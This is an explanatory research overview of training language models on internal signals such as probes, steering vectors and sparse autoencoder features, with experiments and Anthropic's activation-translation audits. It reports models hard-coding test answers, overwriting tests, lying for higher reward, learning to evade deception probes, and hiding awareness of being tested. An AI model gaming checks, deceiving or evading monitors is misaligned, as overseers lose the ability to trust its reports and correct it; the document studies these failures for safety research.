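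Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain as the model changes, for example every 100 steps. If the probe stays frozen, the model may change how it represents a concept so that the probe no longer detects it, but the developer can probably fit a new probe after training. Repeated retraining lets the probe track the concept as its representation changes. Nanda expects this to make the training more effective, but also to leave a model whose concepts are hard for any probe to detect.

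A commenter objected that if a model has moved a concept once and a new probe can still find it, training against the new probe seemed to carry the same risk as before, so there was no reason to accept the first round and refuse the second. Nanda answered that the pressure accumulates. If each round carried a 5 per cent chance of making the concept unreadable to any probe of that type, the chance after 20 rounds would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A risk that is tolerable in one round may therefore not be tolerable over 20, though the real figure is unknown.

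The commenters also disagreed about reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score but no gradient through the probe. Nanda found this less worrying because the score doesn't indicate how to change the model's activations. Another participant expected it to be worse, because a model trained with a gradient would probably learn to fool only the probe in use, whereas one trained with a reward might learn a general way of thinking that sets off no probe. Both arguments are plausible, and only experiments can decide between them.

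The purpose of the training also matters to Nanda. He sees little danger in using internals to make a model write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture, because the detectors that auditors need are unlikely to depend on those concepts. Training against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly, is harder to classify because it makes the model more useful and safer but could also damage a developer's ability to detect deception.

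### Different tools for training and testing

Goodfire responded to the critics by proposing to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. A tool used in training has to run on a vast number of examples, so it must use little compute on each. Testing tools can use more, because a developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once before release. Goodfire suggests sparse autoencoders and similar tools for training. For testing, it would reserve AI agents that investigate a model at length, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

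This would satisfy Kokotajlo's rule if the tools were different enough. Goodfire concedes that they may not be, because the most successful ones share an assumption about how models represent concepts. All of those tools could fail on a model that represented concepts differently. The company calls all the solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

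The first demonstration of training on internal signals, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for hallucinating less. The model in training writes an answer, a frozen copy of the original model reads it, and the probes score the copy's activations. When Goodfire presented the method again in July 2026, Mowshowitz called this "at least better" in *AI 177 Part 2 Wish You Were Here*, but he expected it to fail under enough pressure. He cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The model in training could learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy.

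A reader replied that this is true of any system that grades a model's answers. The trained model can't improve its score by rearranging its own activations, because nobody measures them. That is a good reply to the charge that Goodfire trains the model to hide its thoughts. It also means the frozen copy works much like an ordinary reward model, which scores only the trained model's text.

The safer design loses much of the benefit Nanda hoped for. It can work for hallucinations, because the copy started with the same knowledge as the trained model and its activations may indicate that a claim is doubtful. But the copy's activations for a given sentence are the same whatever the trained model's reasons for writing it. To reward a model for acting from the right motive, a developer would have to read that model's own activations, which brings back the risk of teaching it to disguise them.

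By July 2026 some defenders of training on internals were arguing that probes are a safer training target than the chain of thought. A developer can hold out probes on other layers during training, or fit new ones afterward. But if a penalty drives a model's reasoning out of its written text, no monitor that reads the text can recover it. People can also read a chain of thought directly, so a developer loses more by corrupting it. However, a penalty based on a probe also changes what the model writes, so the two kinds of monitor might deteriorate together. The defenders themselves want more research on how far this happens.

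### Byrnes's exception

Byrnes accepts Mowshowitz's argument completely for ordinary language models. He would make an exception only if interpretability became thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks a different kind of system could learn from internal signals safely, because the human brain already does something similar. People feel good when they believe that a friend they can't see is happy, so the brain's reward must respond to a belief, which is an internal state.

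In Byrnes's account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. In a simplified model, a list b represents what a person believes about a plan, a list d holds the weights that determine how attractive the plan seems, and the plan's score is d·b. The brain adjusts b to improve its predictions and adjusts d in response to reward. An interpretability system could read b and use it to set the reward, which would change only d, so nothing would directly push b to become less readable. In a language model, the same weights produce both what the probe reads and what the model does, so a penalty based on the probe changes both.

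Byrnes qualified this account in a correction dated 13 February 2026. If the system already has two plans for deceiving someone and only one triggers the alarm, the reward will not create the undetected plan, but will make it more common if the system happens to try it. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than penalising a language model's activations, but he doesn't present it as a full solution. He thinks human compassion works this way, and it often fails.

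The exception matters little for current frontier models, which have no such division. One commenter suggested creating it with gradient routing, which confines a training signal to chosen weights, in this case only those responsible for desires. The commenter also pointed out that such weights may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable.

### Who has to prove harm

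A developer has its own reasons not to ruin its detectors, because it uses them to decide whether a model is safe to release and to persuade customers and governments that it is. But the benefits of training on a detector are much easier to see than the harms. The measured rate of cheating falls within days whether the method has reduced cheating or taught the model to cheat undetected, and only a detector that still works can reveal the difference.

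The critic who made the argument about held-out detectors expected developers to go ahead in these circumstances. Unless someone had already shown that a method causes obfuscation, the critic predicted, developers would assume that it might not and use it if it helped with capabilities or deployment. The critic called this a "completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof" and cited past training on the chain of thought. Anthropic had done it, and OpenAI had needed a whole paper to make the case against it. In the critic's view, OpenAI still trained on the chain of thought indirectly through deliberative alignment, without showing that this method avoided the problem.

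Nanda replied that it would be easy to find out whether a given method causes obfuscation, and that he would probably assign the question to a junior researcher. But he didn't think obfuscation alone would rule the method out. Critics would also have to show that the method had failed at its job and only broken the test, or that the interpretability tool it broke was useful and important. He thought critics could make their case more easily for the chain of thought, because anyone can read it and its value is obvious.

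His standard makes sense for deciding what to research, since a ban based on untested assumptions could block a useful method. But it is too lenient for deciding what to use on a frontier model. Outsiders can test a published method on open models, but they can't repeat a developer's private training run, and the developer can always answer that its own version is different. Only the developer can compare how well held-out detectors work before and after that run. So it would be reasonable to ask the developer to make this comparison before using the method on a frontier model, on a smaller model with planted misbehaviour if necessary, and to show that the held-out detectors still work.

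Some critics suspected that Goodfire's investors were counting on the company to sell such methods to frontier developers. Nanda doubted that this was the plan, partly because a sufficiently motivated developer could rediscover the work on its own. If developers can do that, criticizing one start-up would do little to keep the method out of frontier training, and much would depend on the developers' own policies.

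### What developers have promised

Anthropic's clearest published position is on the chain of thought. In its August 2026 statement, Anthropic describes training on a model's chain of thought as "something we work hard to avoid", because this might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It does not say the same there about activations. OpenAI has also recommended against strong training pressure on written reasoning. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has made a public commitment that covers probes and other internal signals.

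In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described the "J-space", a set of internal representations that a model can put into words. They also proposed training a model to name ethical considerations when someone interrupts it in the middle of an answer, in the hope that it would consider them while answering. Because this training uses only text, Mowshowitz wrote in *No Space Like J Space* that it wasn't strictly the forbidden technique of training on a model's internals. He warned that under enough training pressure a model could learn to name the right considerations without acting on them, and that a developer using the method would be tempted to train on the internals as well. He thought Anthropic could resist the temptation and worried more about other companies.

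Anthropic has already made the equivalent mistake with written reasoning, despite intending to avoid it. By spring 2026 it had discovered that some training runs had used the chain of thought, and it traced the problem to several misconfigurations. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* blames the company's processes and warns that training against the chain of thought or interpretability tools makes a model substantially harder to monitor. In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and it added technical safeguards against a repeat.

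A developer that runs probes during training faces a similar risk, because a configuration error could feed the probes' scores into the reward. Even if engineers deliberately keep the scores out of the reward and only discard the episodes that a probe flags, the model is still rewarded for the misbehaviour that the probe misses, and that is the only misbehaviour it learns from. Anthropic faced this kind of incentive in the summer of 2026, when it paused its riskier training tasks and built a classifier to catch attempts to escape from them. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it, but did not publish how.

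## What happens when internal signals enter training

Critics and defenders of training on internals have argued mostly from predictions. By late 2026 researchers had tested some of these on open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the results depend heavily on how the internal signal reaches the weights. A developer can choose among four routes:

- Add a probe's score to the loss and send gradients back through the probe.
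- Subtract the score from the reward in RL, where it acts only as a number.
- Edit the activations while the model trains, then remove the edit.
- Use internals to choose or correct the training data, then train on the result in the ordinary way.

### A probe in the loss and a probe in the reward

The difference between a probe in the loss and a probe in the reward comes down to one term in a formula. Suppose a model with weights θ answers a prompt x with a text y. The usual reward is r(x, y), the probe's score is s(x, y), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer wants to raise the average net reward,

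J = E[r(x, y) − λs(x, y)],

where E is the average over the answers that the model writes. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, s also depends on θ, and the full derivative with respect to θ is

∇J = E[(r − λs) ∇log π(y | x)] − λE[∇s].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y, and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which moving the weights makes y more likely. The expression before the minus sign therefore makes each answer more or less likely according to its net reward. The final term, −λE[∇s], changes the weights so that the same text produces a lower score.

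Policy-gradient methods, the RL algorithms generally used to train language models, leave out the final term because they treat the reward as an external number and never differentiate it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that a probe penalty in the reward therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to write the same text with different activations.

Adding the probe's score to the training loss restores that pressure. With a linear probe, the gradient update pushes a deceptive activation in the same direction as steering against the probe's vector w, and the weights learn to produce that shift without steering. The added loss term does not reward more honest answers.

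A loss on activations can also do very little. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested one that used no probe and penalised changes from the model's original activations during fine-tuning. It had almost no effect on the misbehaviour it was meant to prevent.

A penalty in the reward still changes what the model writes. In the first section's example, the deceptive answer has a reward of 1.0 and a score of 3, and the honest answer has a reward of 0.9 and a score of 0. If one number, z, sets the log-odds of the deceptive answer, the slope of J with respect to z is p(1 − p) times the gap in net reward, where p is the probability of the deceptive answer. When the model writes each answer half the time, the slope without a penalty is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, so training favours deception. With λ = 0.1, the gap becomes 0.7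 − 0.9 = −0.2 and the slope −0.05, so training favours honesty, although no gradient has passed through the probe.

The activations may also change, but only as a side effect of the model learning to write different answers, and this may or may not harm the probe.

### Why the KL penalty matters

The calculation leaves out deceptive answers that the probe misses. They keep their full reward, so training can make them more common if the model ever writes one. The KL penalty limits this. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β:

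π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r′(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the model before training and r′ is the net reward. An answer's final share depends on how likely it was at the start as well as on what it earns. A small β lets a slight advantage in reward outweigh a very low starting probability.

Suppose that a model begins with 50 per cent honest answers, 49.9 per cent deceptive answers that the probe catches and 0.1 per cent that it misses. Honest answers earn 0.9, and deceptive ones earn 1.0 less 3λ if the probe catches them. The formula gives these shares, in per cent:

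| Set-up | Honest | Deceptive, caught | Deceptive, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0 | 49.9 | 0.1 |
| β = 0.01, λ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 97.8 |
| β = 0.1, λ = 0.1 | 87.7 | 11.8 | 0.5 |
| β = 0.1, λ = 0.4 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| β = 0.1, λ = 0.4, honest answers earn 0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 97.5 |

The probe penalty removes the deception that the probe detects, and the KL penalty keeps undetected deception rare. Together they produce an honest model as long as honesty earns nearly as much reward as deception. If honesty earns no reward, the same settings produce a model that deceives almost all the time. Real training only approximates the optimum described here, but the experiments broadly follow this pattern.

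### *The Obfuscation Atlas*

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a coding environment in which a model writes a Python function and can see the test that will score it. The model can solve the problem or hard-code the answer the test expects. They combined the reward with a penalty from a deception probe and varied the strengths of this penalty and the KL penalty.

Raising either penalty made honest policies substantially more likely. When both were high enough, the honest models passed the full set of tests as often as models that had never had an incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study, so honesty did not reduce coding ability in this environment.

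Nanda thinks retraining the probe as the model changes would be more effective but riskier. In the study's experiments, periodic retraining made little difference to how often the models became honest. This removes one reason to take the risk, at least in this setting, but it isn't evidence against his worry about long runs.

Even without a probe penalty, ordinary RL taught the models to hard-code answers when a length penalty made that the strategy with the highest reward. Probes that researchers had trained to detect deception in other situations then became worse at detecting hard-coding. Their AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, so some tended to score hard-coded answers as more honest than honest ones. The models seem to have stopped representing hard-coding as dishonest, and the share of responses that called it acceptable rose from 10–40 per cent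 to 45–65 per cent.

The information was still present in the model, because a new probe trained specifically on hard-coding separated the two kinds of answer perfectly (AUC 1.00). But refitting a general deception probe to the trained model did not restore its performance, so an auditor would have needed to know which misbehaviour to look for. This weakens the assurance that a developer can always fit a new probe after training.

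A probe that works worse after training on internals may have deteriorated just as much under ordinary RL, so a fair test needs a second model trained on the same tasks without the probe penalty. In this study, the penalty didn't increase the drift beyond what ordinary training caused. It could still add to the drift on tasks where honest solutions are much harder to find, because it favours any change in behaviour that lowers the probe's score.

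### When lying pays better

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a harder case where a successful lie received a higher reward than the truth. Their data set, DolusChat, has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks the company's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant can admit the incident or deny it.

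The lie detector was a probe trained on 5 per cent of the data to detect lies from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It read only the original model's activations. Simulated people preferred deceptive answers unless the detector warned them. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie that the detector missed scored 2, and a lie that it caught scored −1. The higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one, and the model learned from these preferences.

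Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of learning from the same preferences. In GRPO, a form of RL, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. It trains on pairs of existing answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other, so the model generates no answers of its own during training.

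With GRPO, the result depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies that it catches. When the detector caught less than roughly 70 to 75 per cent of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85 per cent of its answers. When it caught 95 per cent, 8 per cent of a sample of answers were lies. With DPO, the share of answers that were lies changed gradually and stayed below 25 per cent at all realistic detector settings. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since GRPO has the model generate its own answers and reinforces those with the highest reward.

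In practice, GRPO needed a much better detector than the points alone would suggest. If a model lied regardless of the detector, and the detector caught a share t of its lies, the average lie would earn 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than the 1 point for honesty once t exceeds a third. The detector had to catch more than twice that share because the lies a trained model tells are not a random sample of the lies in the data.

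A KL penalty could make up for a mediocre detector. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, about 90 per cent of answers were deceptive if the penalty's weight, β, was below 0.05, but deception fell towards zero as β increased. The weight mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies. This protection may be hard to use on frontier models because, as Cundy and Gleave point out, developers are using ever smaller KL penalties to let reasoning models learn more from RL.

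They recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, methods with little exploration, strong KL penalties for diverging from an honest model, and a separate detector that is not used in training. Their thresholds come from a single data set and a fixed rule for the simulated labellers, so they may not apply elsewhere. DolusChat also doesn't measure the quality of an answer apart from its honesty, so it is unclear how much these precautions would reduce usefulness.

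### Making the honest answer easier to find

The size of the reward for honesty matters only if the model can find an honest answer. When researchers have rewarded models for the behaviour that a probe detects, leaving them no honest way to earn the reward, the models have learned to evade the probe.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives more direct evidence that this matters. The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments: a coding task where the model can overwrite the tests, a medical chat that rewards flattery, and a biography task that rewards invented facts. In the coding task, adding easier problems to the training set could reduce reward hacking. When the model can solve some problems properly, training rewards honest solutions more often.

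The study applied findings from the coding task to its monitors for the medical and biography tasks, where reward hacking fell from 70–100 per cent to 0 across runs. The coding results were less reassuring. Monitors that gave the model more information to learn from were better at suppressing hacking but less dependable, and high initial accuracy did not guarantee that a monitor would work.

Earlier experiments with the same model and the same kind of loophole compared probe penalties with other defences. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack the tests in 0.09 per cent of its answers. After 200 steps of RL with the loophole open, it successfully hacked them in about 79 per cent. When training penalised answers that a linear probe flagged as hacks, the rate stayed at zero in all three runs, even though the probe classified only about 80 per cent of answers correctly during training.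 A perfect monitor that the researchers had deliberately degraded to 90 per cent accuracy did worse, with hacking averaging 15 per cent because it rose sharply in one run.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a penalty works. The degraded monitor made errors at random, whereas the probe may also have reacted to the early stages of an attempt to cheat. With three runs for each method, chance could explain part of the difference. In the experiments, inaccurate monitors also penalised innocent solutions and slowed the model's progress in coding.

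Discarding flagged answers was less effective than penalising them. Even with a perfect monitor, discarding every hacked answer let the hacking rate rise to 0.9 per cent. Training still rewarded answers that both solved the problem and tried to overwrite the tests, so these attempts became more common. With the probe, discarding failed in one of the three runs. A developer who uses the score only to remove bad episodes may therefore get less protection than one who uses it as a penalty.

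### *Features as Rewards*

Hallucination offers a favourable case, because a model that is unsure of a claim can withdraw it. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* uses this alternative to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The complete system works in five steps:

1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question, and one probe marks the passages that make checkable claims.
2. A second probe estimates whether each claim is false.
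3. If the estimate is high enough, the model sees the claim again in a separate context and chooses to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. The frozen copy of the original model, described earlier, reads the result. One probe scores retractions and another scores corrections, and the developer multiplies that score by two further ratings, for legibility and for staying on topic.
5. RL makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

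Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the training labels for the probes, which then replaced it. Goodfire spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 steps of RL and estimates that Gemini would have cost about $344,000. Using the probes to choose among 256 candidate responses gave correct choices nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's written ratings of its own corrections.

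Goodfire reports 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than in the original model, but most of this reduction requires the probes to remain attached after training:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more careful | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve existing false claims | 13 |
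| Total | 58 |

The total also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections and using the probes to choose among them. With the same monitoring and its corrections inserted into the answer, the untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent. A developer could therefore get more than half of the total reduction by using the probes as a monitor, without training on them.

The change to the model itself looks real but small. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer before and after training, so it didn't lower its error rate by making fewer claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9 per cent of the time. Most benchmark scores moved by a point or less, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2 per cent. Gemini graded both the training data and the final results, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes, although Goodfire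 checked samples by hand.

When Goodfire moved the reward probes from the frozen copy to the trained model, the probes picked out successful corrections about as often as before. Critics had asked for this check, and these are the probes they would most expect to fail it. However, the check covers only 360 steps of RL, and Goodfire says that more optimisation could change the result. The monitor also caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model handled 42 per cent of those badly.

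### Editing activations during training

A developer can also use a direction during training without scoring anything. In preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model learns:

h′ = h + αe.

During training, the developer replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αe, where e is the vector for a trait such as "evil" and α is a positive number. At run time a developer would subtract the vector, but adding it during training can reduce the model's need to learn the trait. Suppose the training examples would push the model 3 units towards the trait. If the developer supplies those 3 units, the model can fit the examples without moving its weights in that direction, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. The developer removes the vector after training,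 and the finished model should then lack the trait.

Kaczér and colleagues tested the method against emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without the "evil" vector. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, first to questions unrelated to the training data and then to questions on the same topic.

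| Training data | Unrelated questions, no vector | Unrelated questions, with vector | Same topic, no vector | Same topic, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Across the four sets, the vector reduced misalignment on unrelated questions by an average of 96.6 per cent, and the answers became more coherent. On three of the sets, it also stopped the model from fully learning the narrow behaviour in the data. A developer may welcome that when the data contain bad medical advice, but it means the vector can block more than the unwanted generalisation.

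The model still learned harmless lessons when it was trained on fixed examples. The method left performance on algebra with redefined operators about the same. On questions in Faroese, which the untrained model could not answer, the score rose from 41.6 to 48.8 per cent. A KL penalty, by contrast, prevented the model from learning the redefined operators, because they required behaviour too far from its starting point.

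Steering with the vector did not work in RL. Ordinary GRPO raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent. With the vector at a strength of 1, accuracy did not improve, ending at 66.0 per cent. At a strength of 5, which had worked well with fixed examples, it fell to 38.3 per cent. This is probably because in RL the model learns from solutions it writes itself, and steering makes those solutions worse. The model also has to work without the vector afterwards. The experiment used 100 test questions and three runs, but the drop is too large to be noise.

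This is a serious limitation, because much reward hacking arises during RL. Two methods that do not use activations worked better at this stage. Inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to be evil during training, left accuracy at 91.0 per cent, and mixing in ordinary safe examples left it between 91.3 and 93.7 per cent. In fine-tuning on the harmful data, a selected 5 per cent of safe examples reduced misalignment by 94.3 per cent, almost as much as the vector did. Inoculation prompting was much less effective on Qwen2.5-7B. As with steering at run time, developers have simpler alternatives to using activations.

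Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach to preventative steering and removes a concept while the model learns. If w is the concept's direction and has length one, the edited activation is

x′ = x − (w·x)w.

Zou and colleagues used this projection at run time. The edited activation always scores 0, so later layers can't use the concept at that point to fit the training data. A small change to x along w leaves x′ unchanged, so no gradient from the loss flows back along w through that layer. The model has to fit the examples in another way, which the developer hopes will be the intended one. If a second direction carries the same concept, the model may learn to use that one.

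Steering a model during training can also make the direction used less effective for steering it later. Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal of harmful requests by steering during preference training. When they steered the preferred answers, the refusal direction became somewhat less effective at steering the trained model, even after they recomputed it. They suggest that the data were training the model against refusal, and that training favored changes that worked around the edit. Steering the rejected answers, so that the edit accounted for the data's unwanted effect instead of opposing it, worked better and left the direction more usable.

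### Repairing the training data

Using internal signals to repair data puts the least pressure on a detector. The developer scores the examples with an existing model, decides which to change and then trains as usual. The model gets no reward for a low score, and its activations during training don't affect the choice of data. Some pressure returns if the developer retrains many times and keeps the version with the best detector score.

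Goodfire's main tests used models and data from Ai2, a research institute that publishes the Olmo models along with their training examples and intermediate versions. In September 2026 Ai2 described how this openness had let Goodfire, in studies from earlier that year, trace a loss of safety back to individual training examples.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* began with a fault in Olmo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. To find the cause, the researchers built two kinds of vector from the activations of the model before DPO:

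- The behaviour vector is the average activation on the later model's compliant answers minus the average on the earlier model's refusals.
- Each training example has its own vector, the average activation on the preferred answer minus that on the rejected one.

They ranked the 378,000 examples by how closely their vectors matched the direction of the behaviour vector. The top-ranked examples were requests for explicit or insulting material in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. They then changed the data and repeated DPO.

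| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 examples | 63 per cent | No loss in mathematics or instruction-following |
| Swap preferred and rejected answers in those examples | 78 per cent | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove examples from the four worst of 20 source models | 84 per cent | No loss in mathematics |

For removals of this size, the probe did better than both a language model that rated toxicity and a gradient-based method. Scoring the whole data set cost about $30 once the probe was built, compared with $500 and $320 for the alternatives. The best result came from using the probe to find bad sources and then removing everything they had written, which suggests that many of the responsible examples had not ranked near the top.

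Bhalla and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tried to find such faults before training. They used SAE features to compare the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, Ai2's later set of about 260,000 pairs. They predicted that the model would learn to express a group of features more often if that group was more active in the preferred answers. Across the whole data set, the predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in what Llama 3.1 8B then learned (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were weaker (R² = 0.58).

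The method found faults that few people would think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of requests for stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers told the story in detail and the rejected ones declined, and the trained model became more likely to write such stories. Another group taught the model to add links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were made up.

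Faults were often easier to detect than to correct. DPO had made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues compared data filtering, steering during training and a concept score in the reward as ways to correct this. Only the reward method fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, and it kept much of the gain in capability. Filtering can only keep the model from learning something in the data, whereas a developer can increase the weight on a reward until the model learns more than it would have from the data.

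None of the methods worked well on narrow faults such as flattering users who propose nonsensical physics. They reduced four such behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically clear. When Bhalla and colleagues pushed harder against flattery in general, sycophancy returned to its level before DPO, and then the model lost accuracy without becoming less sycophantic. The methods also affected related habits, so training against bold text tended to reduce emoji and tables too. SAE features separated these habits better than other probes did, but had a weaker effect on the target habit.

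Broad habits may not come from identifiable examples. In tests with the instruction data for Olmo 3, removing the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that scored highest for a habit, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, generally reduced the habit no more than removing random examples did. The habits appeared even in models fine-tuned only on coding examples. Fine-tuning on almost any instruction data may bring out an assistant character that the model acquired earlier. Refusal was the main exception, which fits the success with Olmo 2 and suggests that harmful compliance was an unusually good target for this kind of repair.

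Filtering training data by reading the examples can also work better than filtering by activations. In a control from the same tests, researchers mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Without filtering, the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a probe ranked highest cut this to 2.7 per cent, and removing the 6,000 that a language model picked out by reading the text cut it to zero.

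## 2026: monitors for hidden misbehaviour, in use and in training

While researchers tried these training methods on open models, frontier developers extended monitoring from users' requests to the models' own behaviour. The probes that Google and Anthropic were using by January 2026 monitored only for misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that neither system therefore had to deal with a model that learns, through RL, to evade its own probe.

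A model's own behaviour is also harder to label. Google trained its misuse probes on a few thousand requests, and a person can tell from reading a request whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. But if a model believed it was being tested and didn't write that down, nobody could tell from the transcript. Researchers can train a hidden motive into a model and build a probe to detect it, as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents, but such a probe may miss a motive that arises in ordinary training. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that needs neither labels nor a planted motive.

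### Putting an activation into words

The tool is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The verbaliser describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must carry much of the information in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair in five steps:

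1. They run the target model, the one they want to study, on ordinary text and record its activations at one layer, about two thirds of the way through. They rescale each activation to length one.
2. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes a few short paragraphs of under 500 tokens.
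3. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear formula turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original.
4. The error is the squared distance between the original h and the guess ĥ, or ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. The reconstructor learns by following the gradient of this error. The verbaliser learns by RL, because a gradient can't pass through a choice of words. Its reward is the error with a minus sign.

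Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the verbaliser wrote two descriptions of it. The reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.6) from description A, an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. It guesses (1, 0) from description B, an error of 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8. Description A gets the higher reward, so training makes descriptions like it more likely.

To score the whole system, the researchers compare the average error L with V, the average squared distance between the activations and their mean:

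FVE = 1 − L/V.

FVE is the fraction of variance explained. If L is 0.08 and V is 0.4, the score is 0.8. A reconstructor that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

The objective doesn't require readable English, so the two models could use a private code and score just as well. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers now fine-tune both models on summaries of text written by another Claude model, which brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4 before RL starts, and they add a KL penalty to keep the verbaliser close to its starting style. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary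 meaning of the words. The writing did get worse as training went on, and the researchers expect that enough training would produce a code.

The method uses RL on activations, but it trains only the verbaliser and the reconstructor. The target model's weights stay fixed, and it isn't rewarded for being easy or hard to translate, so this isn't training on internals in the sense used here.

### What the translations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

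Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, where they helped to solve puzzles including a fault in training. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

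This fixation suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, which would teach the model to guess the user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. If a training team repairs or deletes them, reading activations will have changed the next version's weights without any probe score entering the reward.

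In another case, the audit helped explain a false report. A user asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An auditor couldn't tell from its text alone whether it had planned to mislead the user. The descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the misreported answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned a lie. A separate method, which traces how much each SAE feature contributes to an answer, also showed that the earlier calculation outweighed the tool's result.

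The most important use was to detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't write it down. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In the transcript the researchers show, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle. Its written reasoning didn't mention suspecting a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

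To measure this more systematically, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, translated the activations at each token into a description, and had a language model check whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work inside Anthropic, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

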